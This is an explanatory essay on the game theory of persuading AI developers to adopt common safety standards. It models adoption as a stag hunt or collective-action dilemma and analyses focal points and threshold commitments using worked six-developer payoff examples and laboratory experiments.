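# Focal points and threshold commitments in getting AI developers to adopt common safety standards

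## Adopting a common safety standard as a game

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. A safety standard is a stated practice that several developers could adopt and that outsiders could check them against, such as a rule against selling a new model before an independent auditor has tested it for dangerous abilities. Developers can adopt such a rule without waiting for a law, but a developer that takes on the burden while its rivals do not may fall behind them. Several developers may therefore each be willing to adopt the standard if enough others do, yet none adopts it.

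In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival American firms soon voiced support. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the obstacle is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Focal points and threshold commitments may help with this kind of obstacle. A focal point is an option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. A threshold commitment is a promise that binds only once enough parties have made it. How much either can achieve depends on what the developers stand to gain and lose, which can be set out using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

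### What adopting costs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what a company must do or give up to develop AI responsibly. The company has to collect and check data, test the system, study its likely effects on society and sometimes do new technical research before it can vouch for the result. It may also have to accept worse performance, for example by limiting the speed of self-driving cars, or forgo a lucrative product altogether. All this takes money, but the delay may matter more, since a company that ships first can win customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and can get hold of scarce hardware, data and researchers. The paper adds that a company that comes second can build on the leader's research and see how the market received the first product, so being first may be worth less than developers assume.

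An outside audit adds to the developer's burden. Testing a large model takes computing power that the developer could have used to train the next one or serve customers, and the auditor has to see things that the developer would rather keep from its rivals. The total burden depends heavily on the standard, since a week of tests is much less disruptive than a three-month hold on release.

### The stag hunt, and six developers

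A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, all things considered. A developer's payoff can reflect profit, reputation and a lower chance of disaster. An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it is not necessarily a good outcome.

In a coordination game each party does best by doing what the others do, so more than one outcome is stable. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) puts numbers on the version most relevant here, which comes from a remark of Rousseau's about hunters. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. Switching alone would lower a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3 if both are hunting stag,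 and from 3 to 0 if both are hunting hare, so both outcomes are stable. Both hunters prefer the stag outcome, but if they start with hare, they can rationally keep hunting hare indefinitely.

Suppose there are six developers, and adopting a standard lowers a developer's payoff by 2.5. In the coordination version of the example, an adopter gains 1 for every other developer that adopts, and a developer that stays out gets 0. The benefit might take this form if adopters share test methods and incident reports only with one another. An adopter's payoff is then the number of other adopters minus 2.5. A developer loses 2.5 if it adopts alone and 0.5 if two others also adopt, but it gains 0.5 if three others do.

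"All adopt" is stable because each developer earns 2.5 and would fall to 0 by leaving. "None adopts" is also stable because the first to adopt would fall from 0 to −2.5. No outcome in between is stable. With four adopters, each of the two outsiders could earn 1.5 by joining. With two adopters, each has one companion, loses 1.5 and wants to leave. With three, the adopters have two companions each and would rather leave, while the outsiders see three adopters and would rather join, so whether the group moves toward full adoption or none depends on who moves first.

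### How much trust it takes

Since both outcomes are stable, a developer has to guess whether its rivals will adopt. If it thinks each of its five rivals will adopt with probability p, it expects 5p other adopters, and its expected payoff from adopting is 5p − 2.5. This is positive only when p is greater than one half.

This calculation underlies risk dominance. Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the better bet for a player who thinks the others are equally likely to make either choice. In Skyrms's hunt, a hunter who gives the other a probability q of hunting stag expects 4q from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth hunting only if q is above three quarters. At even odds hare has the higher expected payoff, so hunting hare is risk dominant even though everyone would be better off with stag. In the six-developer example, a cost of 2.5 puts the threshold for p at 0.5, so neither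 outcome is risk dominant. If the cost rises to 3, a developer needs p above 0.6, and staying out becomes risk dominant. If it falls to 2, p above 0.4 is enough, and adopting the standard becomes risk dominant. A modest saving on the cost of an audit could therefore matter more than its size suggests, if it makes adoption the risk-dominant choice.

Skyrms describes models that give some reason to expect groups to drift towards the risk-dominant outcome. In these models, players adapt to what has worked, with a small chance of switching at random, and the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Six companies that can talk to each other are not much like that population, and Skyrms also cites experiments in which people take the risk of hunting stag. Still, the models explain why a better outcome may not come about by itself, even when everyone knows about it.

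The example also favours adoption by assuming that each additional adopter helps a little. Some standards may be worth nothing until everyone has joined. Suppose that an adopter gains 5 if all five rivals adopt and nothing otherwise, with the cost still at 2.5. If each rival adopts independently with probability p, the chance that all five adopt is p⁵, and adopting is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.87. Hume made the same point when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand hardly can.

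Developers that are all willing to adopt a standard may still hold back if their willingness isn't common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Suppose six developers would each adopt if they expected the others to, and a go-between tells each one privately that the other five are ready. None of them knows whether its rivals have been told the same. A developer that suspects a rival hasn't been told has to expect that rival to hold back, and so may hold back itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student privately knows that the instructor will be late. When one student says so aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student can now count on the others knowing. A public statement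 by the six developers can create common knowledge in the same way, provided it makes clear which standard they mean and from what date.

### When staying out always pays

The dilemma version keeps the six developers and the cost of 2.5 and changes only who gets the benefit. Each adopter now gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. For example, every developer benefits from a lower chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, whether or not it has adopted the standard. With k adopters, an adopter gets k − 2.5 and a non-adopter gets k.

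| Other developers that adopt | Coordination: adopt | Coordination: stay out | Dilemma: adopt | Dilemma: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |

In every row of the dilemma, a developer gets 1.5 more by staying out than by adopting, because it avoids a sacrifice of 2.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 that its own adoption would bring it. "All adopt" is therefore unstable, since each developer gets 3.5 but any one of them could get 5 by leaving. The only stable outcome is "none adopts", which leaves everyone with 0. This is a collective-action dilemma, in which all gain if all adopt but each gains more by leaving the sacrifice to the others. The two-player form is the prisoner's dilemma. Economists study the larger form as the public goods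 game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which players may give up what they have, the total is multiplied by some factor, and all share the result equally. In the example the factor is 2.4, because a sacrifice of 2.5 produces 6 in total.

The payoffs from adopting and from staying out can each be drawn as a line against the number of other developers that adopt. The lines cross between two and three other adopters in the coordination version but are parallel in the dilemma. An earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents the crossing lines, where adopting has the higher payoff once enough others adopt, as a many-person stag hunt.

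The practical difference is that trust does not solve the dilemma. A developer does better by staying out even if it is certain that all five rivals will adopt, and the probability p does not affect its decision. The dilemma requires enforcement, meaning anything that makes breaking a rule worse for a developer than keeping it. A penalty of 2 on every non-adopter would be enough here, since it exceeds the gain of 1.5. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat credible commitments as the way to overcome the temptation to break a deal, and count legal systems among the institutions that support cooperation. Where no such institution exists, repeated dealings may supply part of the pressure. In the coordination version, a standard is self-enforcing once everyone has adopted it, because each developer wants to keep it as long as the others do.

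### Which game a real standard creates

Anyone assessing a real standard should ask how a developer would fare if it were the only one not to adopt it. Askell and colleagues give a general model of this choice for two companies. A company's payoff is a when both cooperate, b when only it cooperates, c when only the other does, and d when neither does. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Enough trust can therefore sustain cooperation when a is larger than c, but if c is larger, full cooperation breaks down however much the companies trust each other.

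A standard's benefits push towards coordination if only members receive them, as with shared test results, and towards the dilemma if they spill over to everyone. A close race makes c larger, as Askell and colleagues note, because a few weeks saved may then decide who leads. Liability, regulation and wary customers make it smaller. These pressures can even turn one game into the other. Suppose that in the dilemma version buyers come to expect audits, so that a developer without one loses 0.5 for each rival that has one. A lone hold-out among five adopters then gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3.5 it would get by joining. Universal adoption is now stable, but so is the outcome in which no one adopts. The dilemma has therefore become a stag hunt, in which a developer does better by adopting once at least four others have.

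Whether firms race or hold back also depends on the size of the danger they share. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In their main result, only racing is an equilibrium when that risk is low. At middling levels racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. They also find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, since a firm that defects can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Requiring disclosure as part of a standard adds to firms' costs, but in this model it also makes defection less attractive. The model has only two firms and assumes that a disaster hits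 them equally, so the exact risk levels at which its equilibria change should not be taken as estimates for the real industry.

The developers may also have no common interest in the standard. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both play safe. But unsafe play also carries an accumulating risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better only if the chance of disaster is above roughly 13%. A developer that puts that chance at 5% would expect mutual safety to leave it worse off, and so would see no dilemma to solve.

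Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, and industry observers disagree about them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a dataset of game-theoretic scenarios about AI risk, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development is entirely a prisoner's dilemma, in which continuing always brings a higher payoff and agreements are very hard to enforce. It is a preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, and it concerns the development race as a whole, so it does not settle what game a particular audit rule would create.

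Developers may disagree in the same way, and their disagreement can itself make cooperation less likely. Askell and colleagues point out that if less cautious companies see little danger, cautious ones will expect less cooperation from them and become warier in turn. In the coordination version of the six-developer example, if two developers believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in a dilemma, they don't adopt the standard. The other four can still sustain it, since each has three fellow adopters and gains 0.5. But if a third developer comes to share the pessimists' view, the remaining three have only two fellow adopters each, lose 0.5 by adopting, and have good reason to give up the standard too.

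## How a focal point selects a standard

Developers that are all willing to follow a common standard still have to settle on the same one. "An outside audit before release" could mean a week of tests by a firm that the developer hires, or three months with a government institute, and it could start in January or whenever the auditors are ready. In a coordination game, each of these versions may be stable once everyone has adopted it. But a developer that prepares for one version while its rivals prepare for another goes through the work and expense of adopting a standard that no one else shares. It can't determine from the payoffs which version to pick, so it has to look for something its rivals are likely to notice too.

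### From a salient option to a common choice

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. Many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). New Yorkers who never use the station might well have answered differently.

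The answer works because each person sees that one place stands out and supposes that the other sees it too. Each then expects the other to go there, and has reason to think that the other expects the same of them. Going to the station is therefore the best reply to what the other will probably do, and somebody who prefers the public library gains nothing by waiting there alone.

Schelling thought the cue could be arbitrary and even unfair. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts his example of two army commanders who each have to decide where to halt. A river or a ridge is the natural line, although it leaves one side with more land. The commander who gets less land accepts the line because both expect it and because pressing on would mean a battle.

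Schelling argues that focal points matter even when people can talk, using the case of a negotiation with a deadline. At the last moment, nobody can send another proposal, so each side has to act on what it expects the other to do. The option that would have stood out if they had never talked still stands out then, and because both sides can foresee this, it influences the earlier talks. Developers rarely face so sharp a deadline, though the day a law takes effect, or a summit where executives are due to sign something, may come close.

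The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how a solution can outlast the occasion that produced it. If a telephone call breaks off, both speakers want one of them to ring back and the other to wait. If the original caller rang back last time, that solution stands out the next time. Each success strengthens the precedent, and eventually everyone conforms because everyone expects everyone else to. Lewis called such a regularity a convention, and it can arise without an agreement and last without penalties for breaking it. For AI developers, this means that a practice several of them already follow has an advantage over a better-designed new one.

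A precedent guides people only if they can count on one another to know it. Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies matter largely because everyone in the crowd sees the message and sees the others seeing it. One of his examples is Apple's advertisement introducing the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with existing computers, so it was worth more to a buyer if many others bought it too, and each viewer knew that millions of others were watching.

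### How little it takes to spoil a focal point

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested whether people reason about one another or just give the first answer that comes to mind. They asked people to name things such as a year or an English city. People who only had to say what came to mind often gave their birth year or home town. When payment depended on matching an anonymous partner, most people wrote 1990, then the current year, and London. People dropped their birth year because a stranger would have no reason to think of it.

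Players in that experiment did not care which answer won, so Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, gave theirs a small reason to care. Each student was paired anonymously with a classmate, chose X or Y, and earned money only if both chose the same letter. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76% chose X, according to a review by Isoni and colleagues. At that rate, two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). A larger group would agree less often. If six players each chose X with probability 0.76, all six would agree only about 19% of the time.

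In the unequal versions, a match on X paid one player $5 and the other a little more, and a match on Y reversed the amounts. The share choosing X fell to 52% when the larger payment was $5.10, and was 48% at both $6 and $10. The expected matching rates were 38%, 46% and 47%, all below the 50% expected from tossing coins. If one player chooses X with probability p and the other with probability q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is below one half whenever one of p and q is above one half and the other is below it. At $6 and $10, most players chose the letter that paid them more. At $5.10, the players who would earn more from X chose it less often than the others did, as though each side were deferring to the other. According to Isoni and colleagues, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) broadly replicated these findings with stakes a tenth as large and three times as large.

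AI developers are in the unequal version of this game. Each has built its tests, staff and release schedule around its own practice, so the standard closest to that practice will usually be the easiest for it to adopt. If, in the six-developer example, a familiar audit lowered a developer's payoff by 2 and an unfamiliar one by 3, all six would still prefer either audit to none, but they would disagree about which to adopt. The differences in payoff are also likely to be proportionally larger than ten cents in five dollars.

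Unlike Crawford's students, developers can talk to each other. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993), which Isoni and colleagues also review, two players each had a favourite outcome that paid them 600 points and the other player 200. When they chose simultaneously without communicating, they reached the first player's favourite in 19% of cases. This rose to 62% when the first player moved first, even though the second could not see the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. A single announcement can therefore overcome a considerable conflict of interest. But only one player could send a message, whereas several large developers can each publish their own proposal.

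Conflicting principles of fairness also make agreement harder. In a game that Mehta and colleagues reported in 1992, two players held four aces between them, worth £10 together, and each demanded a share. If the demands came to more than £10, there was no deal. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one player held three aces and the other held one, about half of each group still demanded £5, but a third of those with one ace demanded only £2.50. Of those with three aces, 12% demanded £7.50 and 24% demanded £6, a compromise between splitting the money equally and splitting it in proportion to their aces. Developers could have the same dispute over a safety standard, because "the same for everyone" and "more from the biggest" are both natural ways to share a burden.

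### Negotiating one number

One way to avoid such disputes is to give the parties less to disagree about. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in Munich that tested this. Groups of four people decided how much of their money to invest in a project that benefited all four. They differed in how much money they started with and how much they gained from the project. Each person would individually earn the most by investing nothing, which made the game a collective-action dilemma. Before investing, people chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who did exchanged proposals for three minutes.

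The negotiations came in three forms. Under individual commitments, each participant decided only its own pledge, much as countries did in the Paris climate agreement. Under a "complex common commitment", participants had to agree unanimously on a list that set a separate contribution for each of them. Under a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed a single minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part.

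A rule that enforces the lowest proposal can lead to high proposals, because the player with the lowest one can raise everybody's contribution by raising it. Two of the four players got back 0.4 for each unit that anyone invested. If one of these players alone invests one more unit, that player pays 1 and gets back 0.4. If three participants, including that player, each invest one more unit, the player still pays 1 but gets back 1.2. With only two participants, the player would get back 0.8 and have no incentive to raise the proposal. High proposals are also safe, because nobody has to invest more than the lowest proposal.

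When the experimenters enforced the commitments, people under the uniform rule committed on average 73% of the amount that was best for the group, compared with 40% under individual commitments and 33% under complex ones. Actual investments were higher, at 83%, 45% and 48% respectively, because some people gave more than they had promised. Participation was similar in all three, at 82% to 88%. The complex negotiations failed mainly because only 43% ended in agreement. Each person had reason to hold out for a list that committed the others to more. Where people did agree, their commitments reached 87% of the best level.

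Another version of the experiment supports the view that a focal point had been missing. All four players had the same money and the same gains, so equal contributions were an obvious answer even without a rule imposing them. Investment was 57% under the uniform form and 58% under the complex form, a difference that was not statistically significant, compared with 41% under individual commitments.

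Developers that each publish their own safety policy are closest to the individual form. A uniform commitment might be a minimum number of days of outside testing before any release, which each developer could exceed. The experiment gives some reason to expect that negotiating this one number would produce a more ambitious result than negotiating a separate schedule for each company. But the evidence comes from small groups of mostly young people who earned about €20 each, and Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that changing the form of a negotiation won't automatically produce more cooperation outside the laboratory. They also warn that if the lowest proposal wins, one unwilling party can reduce the standard to nothing. For climate policy, they suggest starting with a smaller club of the main players. A uniform number can also burden developers unequally, since a thirty-day wait is harder on a developer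 that releases a model every two months than on one that releases a model every year. Schmidt and Ockenfels allow that a proportional rule may suit some problems better.

### Thresholds that do not line up

Developers have already published many of the numbers and definitions that a common standard might use. Several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that each company arranges them differently.

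Anthropic had no such threshold. An earlier version of its policy named the danger without setting an exact level, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Google DeepMind had one threshold, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI had two, High and Critical, both defined by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches High if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

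Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same danger, and Anterola and colleagues think the companies could align them. But if few attackers can get access to a model, it might be able to automate such attacks without yet adding harm on a severe scale, and so cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical level had no counterpart at the other two companies. When thresholds differ in these ways, a developer can say that it keeps commitments like its rivals' while acting on a weaker trigger, which puts pressure on the rivals to weaken theirs.

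Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that would leave each developer free to be stricter. They propose one for cyberattacks and another for AI systems that do AI research. The second is based on how fast AI is progressing, and its wording covers all three companies' policies. They judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a threshold. Common thresholds are therefore lacking partly because companies guard their own wording, but also because nobody yet knows where a defensible threshold would be for some dangers.

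### Four candidates

A candidate standard has to be clear, so that developers reading it separately prepare for the same thing. It also has to be checkable, so that rivals and outsiders can tell who has complied.

A date works very well as a focal point because everyone reads "1 January" the same way and can see when it has passed. But a date specifies only when a rule starts, and the rule has to apply to some event. If that event is the release of a model, developers have to agree whether a release to a few selected customers counts, or months of use inside the company.

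Often no number stands out as the obvious place to set a standard. A forum post, *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, gives the example of a limit on the computing power used to train a model, where anybody can ask why the limit should not be higher or lower. The post also criticizes conditional rules, such as stopping research if models show signs of deception, because each party can interpret the condition to its own advantage. The post offers no data, and one commenter replies that an idea usually becomes focal only after people gather around it. Still, the argument helps explain why a thirty-day wait between the start of testing and a model's release could attract agreement more easily than a compute limit. Thirty days is a round number that people know from contracts and notices, and an auditor can confirm both dates.

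Zero is a better focal point than most numbers. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at all. They prefer this to a trigger such as a 5% success rate because someone would have to justify choosing 5%. In the results they collected, no model had completed the attack before 2026. Then GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

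Even this line depends on less visible choices. Models succeed more often when they may use more computation, so the proposal fixes the amount. It also requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the kind of interval that Anterola and colleagues specify, one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which developers would also have to agree on. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries on average would cross the line in about 18% of tests with ten attempts and about 87% of tests with a hundred.

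California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act already define a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have to plan for these figures anyway, and none of them would be giving in to a rival by adopting them. But compliance is hard to check, because someone has to estimate harm that has not yet happened. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They start from about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are their own provisional guesses. Their estimate also covers a whole year, while California's figure applies to a single incident. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether the same model crosses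 the threshold.

A published policy that one company already follows comes with definitions and procedures, and rivals could copy it without lengthy talks. In that way it is like the single announcement that worked so well in Cooper's experiment. But it is also like the birth year in Mehta's experiment, because each developer thinks first of its own policy and has little reason to expect rivals to think first of that policy too. The company can also change its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped the category of computer attacks, and the others then no longer know what they are matching. Outsiders may be unable to check compliance, because companies often rely on their own private tests.

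The strongest proposal would probably combine several of these. For example, it could require thirty days of outside testing before every public release, starting on a fixed date, and borrow its definition of "release" from law. Such a rule is easy to check because it depends on what the developer does, not on how dangerous the model is. For the same reason, it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and a developer could comply fully while learning little from the tests.

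### *Pacing the Frontier*

People in the industry have also tried to make their concerns common knowledge before there is any standard to adopt. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. The count later passed 1,200 (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but they do not ask for a pause.

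Many of the signatories are senior, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

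Because the list is public, none of the signatories can any longer assume that concern about the race is confined to their own company.

A signature does not show whether the person would support using the tools once they exist. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The signatories are also individual employees, and although a few run companies or their research departments, most cannot commit their employers to anything. Because the statement names neither a standard nor a date, even a developer that found it wholly convincing would not know what to prepare for. A later proposal could build on the statement by adding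 those details.

### Agreeing on a rule and keeping it

Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran their experiment without enforcement, and participants knew that their agreements weren't binding. Under the uniform rule, promises averaged 78% of the best level for the group, and investments averaged 52%. Investments averaged only 34% under each of the other two forms, so a single common number had some effect even when there was no penalty for breaking it. But many participants invested less than they had promised, even though they knew exactly what everyone had promised. Enforcement raised investments by 31 percentage points under the uniform rule, compared with 11 and 14 under the other forms, which suggests that enforcement achieves most when the parties have one clear rule to enforce.

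Once two of Crawford's students had settled on the same letter, neither could gain by switching. In a collective-action dilemma, a participant can gain by defecting, and a clear focal point may even help it, because it can tell exactly how long its rivals will wait. If all six developers agree on thirty days of outside testing, and customers reward whoever releases first, one of them can gain by releasing on the tenth day, and choosing a more prominent number than thirty would not remove that incentive.

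## How a threshold commitment works

Players who all prefer the same outcome can fail to reach it even when they have a table of every payoff. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if a single classmate chose 1.

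The students' first choices varied widely and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest effort, according to Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). They seem to have understood the game well enough, because when the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never turn out worse than choosing less, 96% were choosing 7 by the fifth round. When the charge for effort came back, 84% were at the lowest effort within five rounds. Among students who played the original game in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. In a group of fifteen, one cautious person is enough to waste everybody else's effort, and Crawford attributes the collapse in the large groups to uncertainty about what the others would do.

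Six developers that can talk to each other are better placed to coordinate than fifteen students who couldn't, but each developer still risks bearing the cost of a standard that the others don't adopt. A threshold commitment can remove the risk from signing, just as making effort free removed the risk from choosing 7.

### Offer, count, and activation or release

To set up a threshold commitment, somebody drafts a text that names the standard, the number of signatures needed, a deadline for signing and the date on which the standard would start to apply. Developers then sign or refuse, and a person or institution they all trust counts the signatures. If enough developers have signed by the deadline, every signer has to follow the standard from the start date. If too few have signed, all of them are released. This release distinguishes a threshold commitment from an ordinary pledge, which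 binds the first signer even if nobody else signs.

The offer also has to say whether developers can withdraw during the count. If they can, a developer that sees four signatures can't be sure all four will remain at the deadline. The text should also say whether each company counts once or larger ones count for more, and whether a developer that already follows the standard counts without signing.

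In the coordination version of the six-developer example, an adopter gains 1 for every other adopter and loses 2.5 by adopting. If the threshold is four and exactly four developers sign, each signer earns 0.5, and each earns more if others sign too. If fewer than four sign, the commitment doesn't bind them and they earn 0, the same as a developer who refuses. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever at least three others sign.

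The commitment lowers the probability of adoption that a developer must assign to each rival before it is willing to adopt, from above one half to anything above zero. If a developer gives each rival a 30% chance, adopting unconditionally has an expected payoff of −1, while signing has an expected payoff of about 0.11. The gain is small because the threshold will probably not be met, but the developer no longer has any reason to wait and see what the others do.

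Four is the right threshold here because it is the lowest number at which every signer gains. A threshold of three would bind three developers to a standard that leaves each of them 0.5 worse off. A threshold of five or six would also protect signers from a loss, but if only four signed, it would release them from a standard that would have benefited them. Once four have adopted the standard, the other two gain by joining, so it should spread to all six.

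### Free-riders at a threshold

The dilemma version is harder. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a flood dike to separate two reasons for refusing to contribute. A townsperson who works on the dike loses 100 in wasted effort if the others abandon it. If the others build it, the townsperson gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home.

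Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. This removes the fear of wasted effort, because nobody can now lose the 100, but a person still does better by staying at home when the others build. If the mayor instead announces that work will start only if everybody turns up, the temptation to leave the work to others also disappears, because anyone who stays at home prevents the dike from being built and gets 0.

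Developers face both problems in the dilemma version, where each adopter gives every developer a benefit of 1 and loses 2.5 itself. This example assumes that signatures bind, because a signer would otherwise gain by breaking the standard once it applied. A threshold of two would not help, because two adopters would get −0.5 each. With a threshold of three and exactly three signers, each signer gets 0.5 and each of the three outsiders gets 3. Each signer is pivotal, meaning that its signature decides whether the threshold is met. If one refused, the commitment would fail and that developer would get 0 instead of 0.5, so no signer gains by refusing.

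A fourth signer would not be pivotal, because the other three would meet the threshold without it. It gets 1.5 if it stays as one of four adopters and 3 if it withdraws before the deadline and adopts nothing, so it withdraws. A fifth or sixth signer would also gain 1.5 by leaving, so a threshold of three produces exactly three adopters and three free-riders. The six developers get 10.5 in total, half of the 21 they would get if all of them adopted.

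The six developers can form 20 different groups of three, and each developer prefers the groups that leave it out. The commitment doesn't specify which three should sign. All six may hold back in the hope that others will sign, and then the deadline passes with too few signatures.

With a threshold of six, every developer is pivotal. Each gets 3.5 if all sign and 0 if it refuses, so none can free-ride on the others. But a single refusal, for whatever reason, voids the commitment for everyone.

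### The price of unanimity

Suppose each of six developers signs with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. All six then sign only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At least five sign 89% of the time, and at least four 98% of the time. Lowering the threshold from six to five therefore removes about three quarters of the failures. Some people will refuse even a choice that cannot hurt them. When effort was free, 96% of Van Huyck's students chose 7, and at that rate everyone in a group of fifteen would do so only about 54% of the time.

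These figures assume that refusals are accidents, such as a board voting no because of an unrelated lawsuit, and are equally likely at every threshold. But in the dilemma version developers also refuse because they hope to free-ride, and a lower threshold gives them a better chance of doing so. If the six developers are alike and can't arrange who will free-ride, there is one equilibrium in which each signs with the probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive to the others. That probability is about 22% at a threshold of three, 60% at four and 89% at five. At six, signing is never worse than refusing, so all of them can be expected to sign.

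| Threshold in the dilemma version | Signer's payoff if just met | Outsider's payoff if just met | Chance of being met if each signs with probability 0.9 | Chance of being met if developers calculate whether to free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 99.9% | 13% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 98% | 55% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 89% | 87% |
| 6 | 3.5 | no outsiders | 53% | 100% |

The last two columns show that a low threshold is safest if refusals are mostly accidental, and a high one is safest if they are mostly calculated. Real refusals are likely to be a mixture, and in this example a threshold of five does well on either assumption. It allows for one refusal but makes it risky for any developer to count on being the one that refuses. Different payoffs would change these numbers and could raise or lower the best threshold.

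A unanimity requirement also gives each developer a veto, which it can use to bargain for a weaker standard. The commitment fails if even one developer sees too little danger to want the standard, since that developer loses nothing by voiding it.

### Why "nobody signs" can survive

Economists call the yes-or-no form of this arrangement an assurance contract, because it assures each person that enough others will contribute. A closely related arrangement, the provision-point mechanism, lets people choose how much to give. The project goes ahead if the total covers its cost, and otherwise everyone gets a refund.

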